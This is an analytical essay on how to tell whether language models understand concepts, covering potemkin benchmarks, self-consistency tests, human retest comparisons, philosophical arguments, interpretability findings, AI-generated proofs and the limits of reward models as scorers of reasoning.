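An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this is usually enough to test people, because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

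They make this precise as follows. Let *X* be the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each member of *X* that a person would accept as valid and 0 to each that they would reject. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of all interpretations that humans can have. A keystone is then a set *S* of members of *X*, with none to spare, such that

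if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In words, a human who gets everything in the keystone right must have the correct interpretation of the whole concept. The spoons can serve as a small example. Suppose that *X* contains just three statements and that people interpret them in only three ways:

| Interpretation | "In a cool room, metal feels colder than wood" | "In a sauna, metal feels hotter than wood" | "To a hand that has held snow, metal at 20 °C feels colder than wood" |
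|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metal is a cold material | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metal exaggerates heat and cold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An imaginary language model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The statement about snow is a keystone by itself, because only people who understand reject it. The sauna statement is not a keystone, because a pupil who relies on the rule that metal exaggerates heat and cold also gets it right. The model in the last row gets the snow statement right but the sauna statement wrong. This is a potemkin, and it can occur only because the model's interpretation is not one that people have.

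Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for language models if *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as *F*ₕ, the set that people can have. It would be enough for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to be in *F*ₕ. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model may pass an exam written for people without understanding the subject.

The reasoning is valid, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is harder to show that a particular set of questions is a keystone, because that requires knowing every way people misunderstand the concept. If even one pupil had the interpretation in the last row, the snow statement would not be a keystone, and the paper gives no method for ruling out such pupils.

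### Defining 32 concepts and then using them

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. Their benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it). Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct.

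The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they had to label examples as genuine or not. For literary techniques and game theory, each concept had ten examples, half of them genuine. For the biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority vote which biases each post showed. In generation, the models had to write an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, they had to change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

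The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails to use a concept that it has defined correctly. Over all seven models it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These figures are not on the same scale. A model that answered yes/no questions by tossing a coin would get half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The plain error rates, in per cent, are:

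| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The doubling has a reasonable justification. A model that knew the answer to 45 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would get 27.5 per cent wrong, and doubling that gives 0.55, the share it guessed. But a reader who takes 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think the models did twice as badly as they did. The doubled figure also makes classification look like the hardest task, when the models made the fewest mistakes on it. This misreading is easy to make because the paper defines the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly before mentioning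 the scaling. Only the classification rate needs halving to recover the error rate, since the generation and editing figures are already plain error rates. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL, for example, have a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory because all their attempts failed.

Some of these errors may have little to do with the concept. In one generation task in game theory, the model is given the probabilities with which one player chooses among three actions, and must construct a game in which a given response is the other player's best. A model could know exactly what a best response is and still make an arithmetic mistake. Psychologists can also reasonably disagree about the labels for the biases, such as whether a stranger's post shows catastrophising. DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent of the classifications wrong in game theory, where logic determines the labels, and 41 per cent wrong for the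 biases.

Even so, a model that can define a concept but gets more than a quarter of yes/no questions about it wrong has not shown that it can use the concept reliably. This is true whether or not a correct definition shows that a person understands the concept.

### Models that mark their own answers

A model that fails to use a concept may have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or may apply different ideas at different times. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had the original seven models and two more write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether what it had written was an example. A model that consistently treats a haiku's middle line as having eight syllables would write such a poem and later approve it, so this test would not detect the error.

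The average incoherence score was 0.22, which is also a doubled figure, so the models' answers conflicted about 11 per cent of the time. Before doubling, the rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. In game theory, Claude-3.5's answers conflicted on 52 per cent of its examples, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. At least some of the failures therefore came from inconsistent ideas rather than a steady misconception.

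Another procedure doesn't require researchers to choose the concepts or people to mark the new answers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model is right, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error. The same model then marks all the answers, and the researchers count how often it rejects an answer meant to be right or accepts one meant to be wrong. The rate was 31 per cent, which the researchers doubled to give a score of 0.62.

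In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then rejected that answer when marking it.

Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that when the marker rejects an answer, either the answer or the marker is wrong, and either mistake would show that the model misunderstands the concept. If the marker accepts a wrong answer, the model has misunderstood twice but neither mistake is counted, so the true rate could only be higher.

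The second part of this argument is sound. The first part assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but disagreements can have other causes. Suppose a model understands everything and marks perfectly, but one in five of the "subtle errors" it introduces is harmless, such as a changed word that leaves the answer true. Out of 100 answers, 50 are originals and 50 are altered. The model correctly accepts ten of the altered answers, and the procedure records these as ten mistakes. Doubling the resulting error rate of 0.10 gives a lower bound of 0.20 for a model that misunderstands nothing.

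The marking instructions can also cause disagreement, because they require everything in an answer, including the reasoning, to be completely correct. A model that marks strictly may reject its own right answer over a loose phrase. A question that the model wrote may also be ambiguous or require some further knowledge. Mancoridis and colleagues say that they did not find unrelated questions to be a problem when they read examples, but they give no count. The 31 per cent is a minimum for how often something went wrong in writing, answering, altering or marking, not for how often the models misunderstood a concept.

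The two self-marking procedures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 had by far the highest incoherence scores, 0.64 and 0.61, but Claude-3.5 had the lowest of the nine lower bounds and GPT-4o the third lowest. Gemini-2.0 had an incoherence score of only 0.09 but the highest lower bound, 0.86. If both procedures measured how poorly a model grasps concepts, their rankings should be roughly the same.

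### Whether people would do any better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to any people, so they did not test the claim that potemkins are foreign to human thinking. Students do memorise statements that they can't use, as Hestenes's interviews about buoyancy showed. If people who define a concept correctly often fail to use it, then a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is failing as people do.

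Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept the complaint that one definition is too little to go on. They say that a student who can state the quadratic formula may still need to apply it a few times before anyone trusts that the student understands it. They therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and a number of correct classifications. As the keystone grew, the models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further classification questions. This answers the complaint well, but it doesn't show that people who passed the larger keystone would have done better than the models.

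The researchers answer the objection that people would also fail the tasks by giving examples of mistakes that, in their view, no human who understood the concept would make. The individual examples are persuasive. GPT-4o's failed rhyme, for instance, is an odd mistake for someone who has just explained the rhyme scheme. But the researchers chose these cases to make their point, so the cases can't show what share of the 27.5 per cent a person would also have got wrong. They could easily test this by giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

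Research on students gives a rough idea of how consistent answers tend to be. For *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory* (2011), Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues gave the inventory, a 30-question mechanics test, to 100 students at a college in Montreal twice within a week. The students had no mechanics teaching or revision in between and did not know they would take the test again. On average, they changed about nine answers each (31 per cent).

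The students' total scores hardly changed. The average went from 46.9 to 48.5 per cent, and scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.89. Students changed 18 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones and 19 per cent of their wrong answers to right ones. Because they got about half the questions right, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Students kept a right answer 82 per cent of the time but repeated the same wrong answer only 57 per cent of the time, so most of the inconsistency was in the questions they first got wrong.

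Some groups of students answer another mechanics test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, more consistently than others. Davenport tested introductory students twice, four weeks apart, with no formal physics teaching in between, and they answered only about 60 per cent of the questions the same way. The figure was about the same for students who had already taken the course. In *Retention of conceptual learning after an interactive introductory physics course* (2020), just over 80 per cent of students gave the same answer to each question in a later term. Many of those students had scored above 90 per cent the first time, and the study suggests that a weaker group might change more of its answers.

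These figures can't be compared directly with the models' 11 per cent. The students chose among several options, days or weeks apart, while the models judged their own examples with a yes or no. The Montreal students also averaged less than half marks, so they poorly represent people who have just defined a concept correctly. But the retests do undermine the formal argument's assumption that each person has a single fixed interpretation, since a student who changes nine answers in a week doesn't have one. Shifting answers alone are therefore not a sign of a non-human kind of misunderstanding.

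A marker who checks for consistency can learn little about a student from one changed answer, because almost every student changed some answers in the retests. The total over many questions is much steadier.

### Newer models

No one appears to have rerun the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026, so its error rates describe systems that developers have since replaced. The closest successor, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), applies the same idea to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

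Beger and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to define its rule as a program, which avoids arguments about whether a definition in words is good enough. It also had to classify five pairs of grids as following the rule or not, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent.

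Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The models did somewhat better than their separate task scores would predict this way, because a model that passed one task on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. They also ran mostly at low effort settings, which may have lowered their scores. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. There is again no proper human baseline. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual way, but nobody measured how well people do on the other five tasks.

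Beger and colleagues report that models often contradict a rule that they have stated correctly. On the 400 puzzles, when a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected here, since a correct program and a wrong answer can hardly agree. They did in some cases because a program counted as correct if it handled the puzzle's own examples, and it could still fail on others. The figure shows that most of these mistakes did not come from faithfully applying the stated rule, but it doesn't show how often the models made them.

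GPT-5.4 also behaved rather like the students in Montreal. It passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it did so in both runs on only 146 puzzles.

A marker with time for five questions can ask for five different uses of a concept or the same use five times. Beger and colleagues compared the two on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, and variety did slightly better. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for five rounds of a single task. Without the task of making up a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

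Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested self-marking again in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, using 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models approved 94 per cent of their own examples and confirmed 83 per cent of their own non-examples. Averaging the two gives a disagreement rate of about 11.5 per cent, almost the same as in 2025, though the concepts and instructions were different.

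They did worst when they had to answer a question correctly but leave a gap in the reasoning, and later say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They called it incomplete only 46 per cent of the time. Either they had not left a real gap or they overlooked it afterwards, and a marker who overlooks such gaps can't apply a link criterion.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with accuracy, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The comparison included at most ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test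 with the gap in the reasoning.

One such difference may lie in the design of the tests. In all ten yes/no tests, the consistent answer is "yes", even for non-examples, where the question is whether the text is an invalid example. A model that agreed with everything would therefore get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated the tendency to agree from consistency. The 2025 incoherence test was better protected because it always asked whether the text was an example, and half of the texts were non-examples. A teacher who writes pairs of questions can likewise make "no" the consistent answer about half the time.

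## What a pass or a failure shows about a language model

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes two common reactions to language models' test results. Some people who see a model solve a hard problem ask how it could do so without understanding, while others who see it fail an easy one ask how it could fail if it understood anything. Both inferences can be wrong, because a model may pass by some means other than understanding, or fail despite having the understanding it needed.

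### Arguments that no written test can settle it

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could answer every question correctly and understand nothing. He imagined sitting in a room, knowing no Chinese, while people outside passed in questions written in Chinese. An English rule book told him which Chinese symbols to send back, so his replies were as good as a native speaker's even though he understood neither the questions nor the replies. A computer running a program also handles symbols by rule, so he concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

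Many philosophers reply, as Freeborn recounts, that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. His critics replied that the program he is running might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a brain cell takes part in understanding without understanding anything.

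Both sides of the debate over Searle's Chinese room accept that, with a good enough rule book, the room will answer correctly about the spoons in the sauna and the hand that has held snow. Searle's argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system that handles them, so a marker can't use it to judge whether a model can apply facts to new cases.

Ned Block described a simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in, say, an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would seem as clever as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that sceptics in effect treat language models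 as real-world approximations of this machine.

The standard reply is that the table would be too large to build. If the judge has only ten sensible choices for each word, then after 100 words the judge could have typed any of 10¹⁰⁰ messages, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that nobody could build the machine, but he needed it only to be logically possible, because he wanted to show that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different things.

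A marker judging a real model can still use the reply. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, far too little to hold the table. If such a model keeps up an open-ended conversation, it must be constructing its answers from something much smaller than a list of conversations.

This reasoning works only if the test is open-ended. MMLU has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a table of their answers would fit easily on a phone. Even without a table, a system can answer correctly without understanding, by relying on shallow associations between words. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a 2021 experiment by Yanai Elazar and colleagues on the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one of the challenge's questions, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The solver must say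 whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense, and the early language model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can get the answer from the word "repaired" alone.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, since meaning connects words with things outside language. They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander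 writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Some critics reply that the meaning of a word lies largely in its connections with other words, which text does contain. Beckmann and Queloz trace this idea to a long philosophical tradition. Other critics point out that many models are now trained on images too, and that even text-only models were trained on far more than two people's messages.

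Unlike Searle and Block, Bender and Koller predict that the system will fail in a situation that differs from those it has read about, so a test result could count against their prediction. Good advice about bears would be poor evidence against it, because people have published so much advice on the subject. A better test would use a problem that nobody has solved in writing.

### The two camps in 2023

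Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described two sides of the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). One camp held that the best models truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other held that models had learned the form of language but not its meaning, because they had no experience of the world. Mitchell and Krakauer cited a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

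The survey asked what was possible in principle, so even perfect test scores would not necessarily have changed anyone's answer. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there might be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that tests designed for people might not detect the kind that models have. Researchers have since looked for that kind of understanding inside the models.

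### Looking inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz, like Grimm, take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They ask which mechanism inside a model makes these connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding.

At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through a feature, a pattern of internal activity that responds to that thing however a text presents it. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. To test whether the model used this feature, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This change suggests that the feature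 affects the model's answers and is not just a by-product.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features into facts and may track those facts as they change. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so a disc may change colour several times after it is played. Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At best, it got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong.

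A probe can find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc from black to white, and the model began to suggest moves that were legal only on the altered board. It also made legal moves in games that began with an opening excluded from its training, though that opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games. These results count against Bender and Koller's general claim, since a system trained only on lists of moves had built a working model of the board they described. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, all visible to the players, so the result doesn't show that text is enough to learn about bears.

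In principled understanding, the top tier, one procedure replaces many memorised facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. The model soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

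The model had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 making a full turn. It combined two angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

On a circle of 113 steps, a turn of 126 steps ends in the same place as a turn of 13, so the model needs no separate step to wrap the sum round. On a single circle, 13 would score 1 and its neighbours 12 and 14 would score about 0.998, which is too close to separate reliably. The model therefore used five circles turning at different speeds and added their scores, so that only the right answer scored highly on all of them. The researchers switched off either this mechanism or everything else at various points in training, which let them measure how much the model relied on the mechanism and how much on memorised sums.

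Beckmann and Queloz don't say what would refute their account, but the experiments they rely on could have turned out differently. Changing the record of a disc might have had no effect on the moves, or the model might have added just as well without its circles. Similar experiments could test a claim about spoons. If researchers found the model's internal record of which way the heat flows, they could reverse that record and see whether the answer changed from "colder" to "hotter". If the answer stayed the same, the model had reached it some other way.

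A language model often has several ways of doing the same task. Beckmann and Queloz call it a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to content can override it. As a result, models accept a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one with absurd premises.

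Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success on tests can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow rules. This seems right about any fixed set of tests, but it may be too pessimistic. Teachers can't look inside a pupil's head either, but they can still rule out shallow rules one by one with questions like the one about snow.

### Memorising as a failure to compress

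On Freeborn's account, a system understands some property of a thing if it contains a model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising cases, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. This account doesn't depend on finding a particular mechanism. It implies that understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale.

To define memorisation, Freeborn uses the length of the shortest description of some data. Let *D* be the data, *H* a hypothesis about them and *L* the length of a description in bits. The hypothesis compresses the data if

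*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* given *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained takes less space than listing the data. A clock with 113 hours has 12,769 possible sums, and a list of their answers takes about 87,000 bits. The instruction to add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113 takes one line and leaves nothing unexplained. Someone who memorises the sums saves no space, because each new sum needs a new entry.

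Freeborn points out that a short description can be wrong. Suppose a pupil has only compared metal and wooden spoons in cool kitchens. "Metal feels colder than wood" fits every case the pupil has seen and is shorter than the true explanation, but it fails in a sauna, where metal feels hotter.

Two tests follow from this account, and a system that fails either is probably memorising. The first is to change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the predictions stay the same, as Fluri and colleagues did when they rotated chess positions. The second is to estimate whether the system's description of the subject grows in step with the number of examples it has seen. Nobody can easily measure how many bits a large language model devotes to heat, so a marker will have to rely on the first test. But the pupil from the cool kitchens would also pass that test if the marker only swapped the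 spoons for forks. Freeborn treats stability as necessary but not sufficient, so a marker also needs to ask what-if questions.

Freeborn argues that AI systems of this kind often have real but "fractured" understanding. They learn genuine regularities but combine them piece by piece instead of deriving them from a few principles. Freeborn trained a network on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations to predict where Mars appears in the sky on a given date. The network captured the planet's regular cycle and its backward loops, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit. Another version, which had to describe the orbit as an ellipse, produced a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn admits that this version had some of Kepler's insight built in.

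According to Freeborn, patchworks are common because they are easier to find than a general rule, and once a patchwork makes few errors, training does little to replace it. This would explain why the same system impresses one observer and disappoints another.

A hypothesis of fractured understanding is hard to test because it can accommodate almost any mixture of passes and failures. Freeborn even allows that some systems find a unified rule. It is easier to test Freeborn's claim that this should happen when training rewards simplicity and the subject has a simple rule to find. Training that penalises large parameters rewards simplicity, and the clock-addition model stays in its memorising phase without such a penalty. If systems regularly found unified rules without any reward for simplicity, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Freeborn has not yet applied the account to large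 language models, which would mean asking separately whether they understand language and whether they understand the world it describes.

### Failures from missing facts and from unused ones

A model can fail a question for reasons that have little to do with understanding the subject. It may answer a famous version of the problem instead of the one it was given, as the models did with Monty Hall. It may also fail to retrieve facts it has and needs.

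*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a Google study, measured how often this happens. The researchers used a language model to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each, then tested 13 models. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it in a setting like the original article, for instance by completing a sentence. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions.

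Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without first writing out their thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent when they wrote it out. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered about 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of those it had not encoded.

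The study also changes how the "reversal curse" should be understood. Models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but they were at least as good at picking those answers out of a list. They had stored the facts but had trouble retrieving them from the unfamiliar direction.

If a model can supply a fact only in something like its original paragraph, it is close to purely reciting it. When these two models answer directly, that applies to roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. The models may have stored slightly fewer than 95 per cent of the facts, because the surrounding text can help them guess. For example, an article about a physicist from Warsaw makes "Polish" easy to guess. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

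If a model fails a question about how facts connect, an examiner should ask it again and supply the facts. For the snow question, the examiner could add that metal conducts heat better than wood and that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones. If the model then answers correctly, it had trouble recalling or selecting the facts, but if it still says the metal spoon feels colder, it has failed to connect them.

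Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, gave models pairs of patents with very similar wording and asked whether the two described the same invention. No pair did, because patent examiners had approved each patent as new. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, misclassified about 70 per cent of the pairs as the same invention.

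Wu and colleagues then had the model write six questions about each patent, asking for background knowledge that would help. The model answered them from memory in one condition and with the help of passages from scientific papers in another. It made far fewer mistakes after answering from memory, and the passages reduced mistakes further, but by less. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had not been using it.

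The result could have another explanation. As in Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes/no tests, the expected answer never varied. Here it was always "no", so anything that made the model say "no" more often would look like better understanding. The prompt asked what knowledge would help it "better distinguish between these two patents", which suggests that they differ. The wording of a question also easily changes small models' answers. Mistral 7B tended to say "yes" both when Wu and colleagues asked whether two patents were the same and when they asked whether the patents were different. A fairer test would mix matching and non-matching pairs. The conclusion fits the Google study, but this evidence alone makes it only plausible.

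### Passes that recitation can't explain

Older tests gave good reason to distrust a pass. Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri and colleagues examined how GPT models multiplied large numbers and found correct final answers reached through completely wrong steps. Dziri took this as a sign of memorisation. Elazar thought that doing well on a dataset shows only that a model does well on that dataset.

Asking a language model to prove an open mathematical problem avoids these weaknesses. The model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. The steps of a proof are the answer, so the answer can't be right if any step is wrong, and a program called Lean can check each step.

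On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies, on the usual assumptions, that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. The proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing out information at greater length so that a few spot checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz compared the new code with those specialists already used and found that it was different from all of them.

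The model could have assembled the proof from existing work, since it had a rich literature to draw on. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of the AI proof. But human mathematicians also build on what they have read, and using known results to reach an unknown one is not recitation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field.

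A model that repeated what experts believed would sometimes get the answer wrong. Multiplying two square grids of *n* by *n* numbers takes roughly *n* to the power ω steps by the best possible method, and mathematicians had sought the exact value of ω since the late 1960s. In November an OpenAI model proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades colleagues were often extremely confident that it was 2. Under Collins and Thorne's idea of overshadowing, one would expect the model to give that popular answer instead.

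These results rule out the possibility that the models are lookup tables or can only rearrange conclusions people have already published. Sceptics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the conjecture in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Beckmann and Queloz question whether models can discover a new principle after training, but a new construction for an unsolved problem is good evidence that some can.

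The system could not feasibly have found the proof by guessing blindly until the checker accepted something, because the number of possible proofs multiplies with every added step. Block's table grows in the same way. Something in the system must have picked out the promising steps, which requires some grasp of how one mathematical fact bears on another. A correct proof doesn't show whether that grasp consists of a few principles or thousands of local tricks, since it would look the same either way. It also doesn't refute Searle's argument, since he could have produced the proof from a rule book.

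The proofs are weaker evidence about subjects without a checker. Lean rejects every faulty step, so a system can find out which of its attempts have failed. No program can check an account of why a war began as reliably. In Freeborn's terms, a system might have a unified grasp of one subject and a patchwork for another. A proof by one model is also little evidence about a smaller or older one.

These results are even weaker evidence that a model can explain things to people. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without saying why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. A marker looking for stated connections might have failed a paper in which every step was correct.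 Finding a proof therefore doesn't show that the model can tell which connections a reader needs.

OpenAI's Astra model gave a better sign of understanding when Moshkovitz asked what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee. It combined claims from all over the paper into reasonable statements. A marker who wants to know whether a model can explain the cold spoon also has to ask. A model that can prove a new theorem can very probably work out what happens in a sauna, but it may still answer the original question with the textbook's explanation.

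## Whether reward models can judge the quality of reasoning

The proof checker Lean can check an AI-written proof, but language models mostly write prose that nobody will translate into formal mathematics. Reinforcement learning also requires a score for every answer the model writes during training, far more than people could mark. Developers therefore rely on automatic scorers. Some read only the final answer, and those that read the reasoning may still be unable to judge its quality.

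### What each scorer reads

Suppose we ask two models, "Which spoon feels colder, and why?" Both answer "The metal one", but one adds the list of facts and the other adds the connected explanation.

| Scorer | What it reads | What it returns | The two spoon answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer and an answer key | Right or wrong | Same mark, since both say "metal" |
| Scalar reward model | The question and the whole answer | One number | May score differently, for no stated reason |
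| Process reward model | The question and the answer, divided into steps | A score for each step | Same marks if it checks only whether each sentence is true |
| LLM judge that writes reasons | The question, the answer and any rubric | Reasons, then a score or verdict | Different marks if it applies a link criterion correctly |
| Proof checker such as Lean | A formal statement and a formal proof | Accepted or rejected | Can't read either until someone translates them |

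An answer checker tests only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish two answers that differ only in their reasoning. It can also misjudge the final answer, for instance by rejecting "0.5" because the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14 per cent of right ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of right answers.

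A scalar reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If answers A and B score *s*(A) and *s*(B), the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

A lead of two points means the reward model predicts about an 88 per cent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the people whose choices trained the model preferred connected explanations, it can learn to score them higher. But the connected answer about the spoon is also twice as long as the list, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the connections or the length raised it.

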